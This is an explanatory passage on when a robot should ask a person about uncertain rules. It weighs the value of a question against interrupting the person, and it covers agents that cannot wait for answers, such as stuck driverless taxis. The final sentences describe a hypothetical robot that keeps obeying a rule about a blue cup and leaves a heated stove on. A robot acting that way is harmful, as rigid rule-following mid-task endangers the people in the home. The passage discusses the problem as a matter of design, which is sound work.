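The person's time limits how many doubts a robot can resolve by asking. Identifying one formula out of 25 takes at least five yes-or-no questions in the worst case, and many of the answers wouldn't change what the robot does. It should ask only about prohibitions that rule out what it would otherwise do, and only if the gain justifies interrupting the person. If C had a probability of 0.01 in the vase example, the answer would be worth only 0.01V. People who get too many trivial questions may also stop thinking about their answers and make more errors.

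An agent can't always wait for an answer. The driverless taxis in San Francisco got stuck because so many asked for help at once, and a train in a tunnel has no safe place to wait. A robot should check whether any rules block its goals before it sets off, and ask about those rules while waiting is still harmless. But some conflicts appear only during the task, for example if somebody puts the blue cup in front of the stove's knob while a pan is heating. Unless the designer has specified what to do when nobody answers, a robot under the split keeps obeying the rule about the cup and leaves the stove on.
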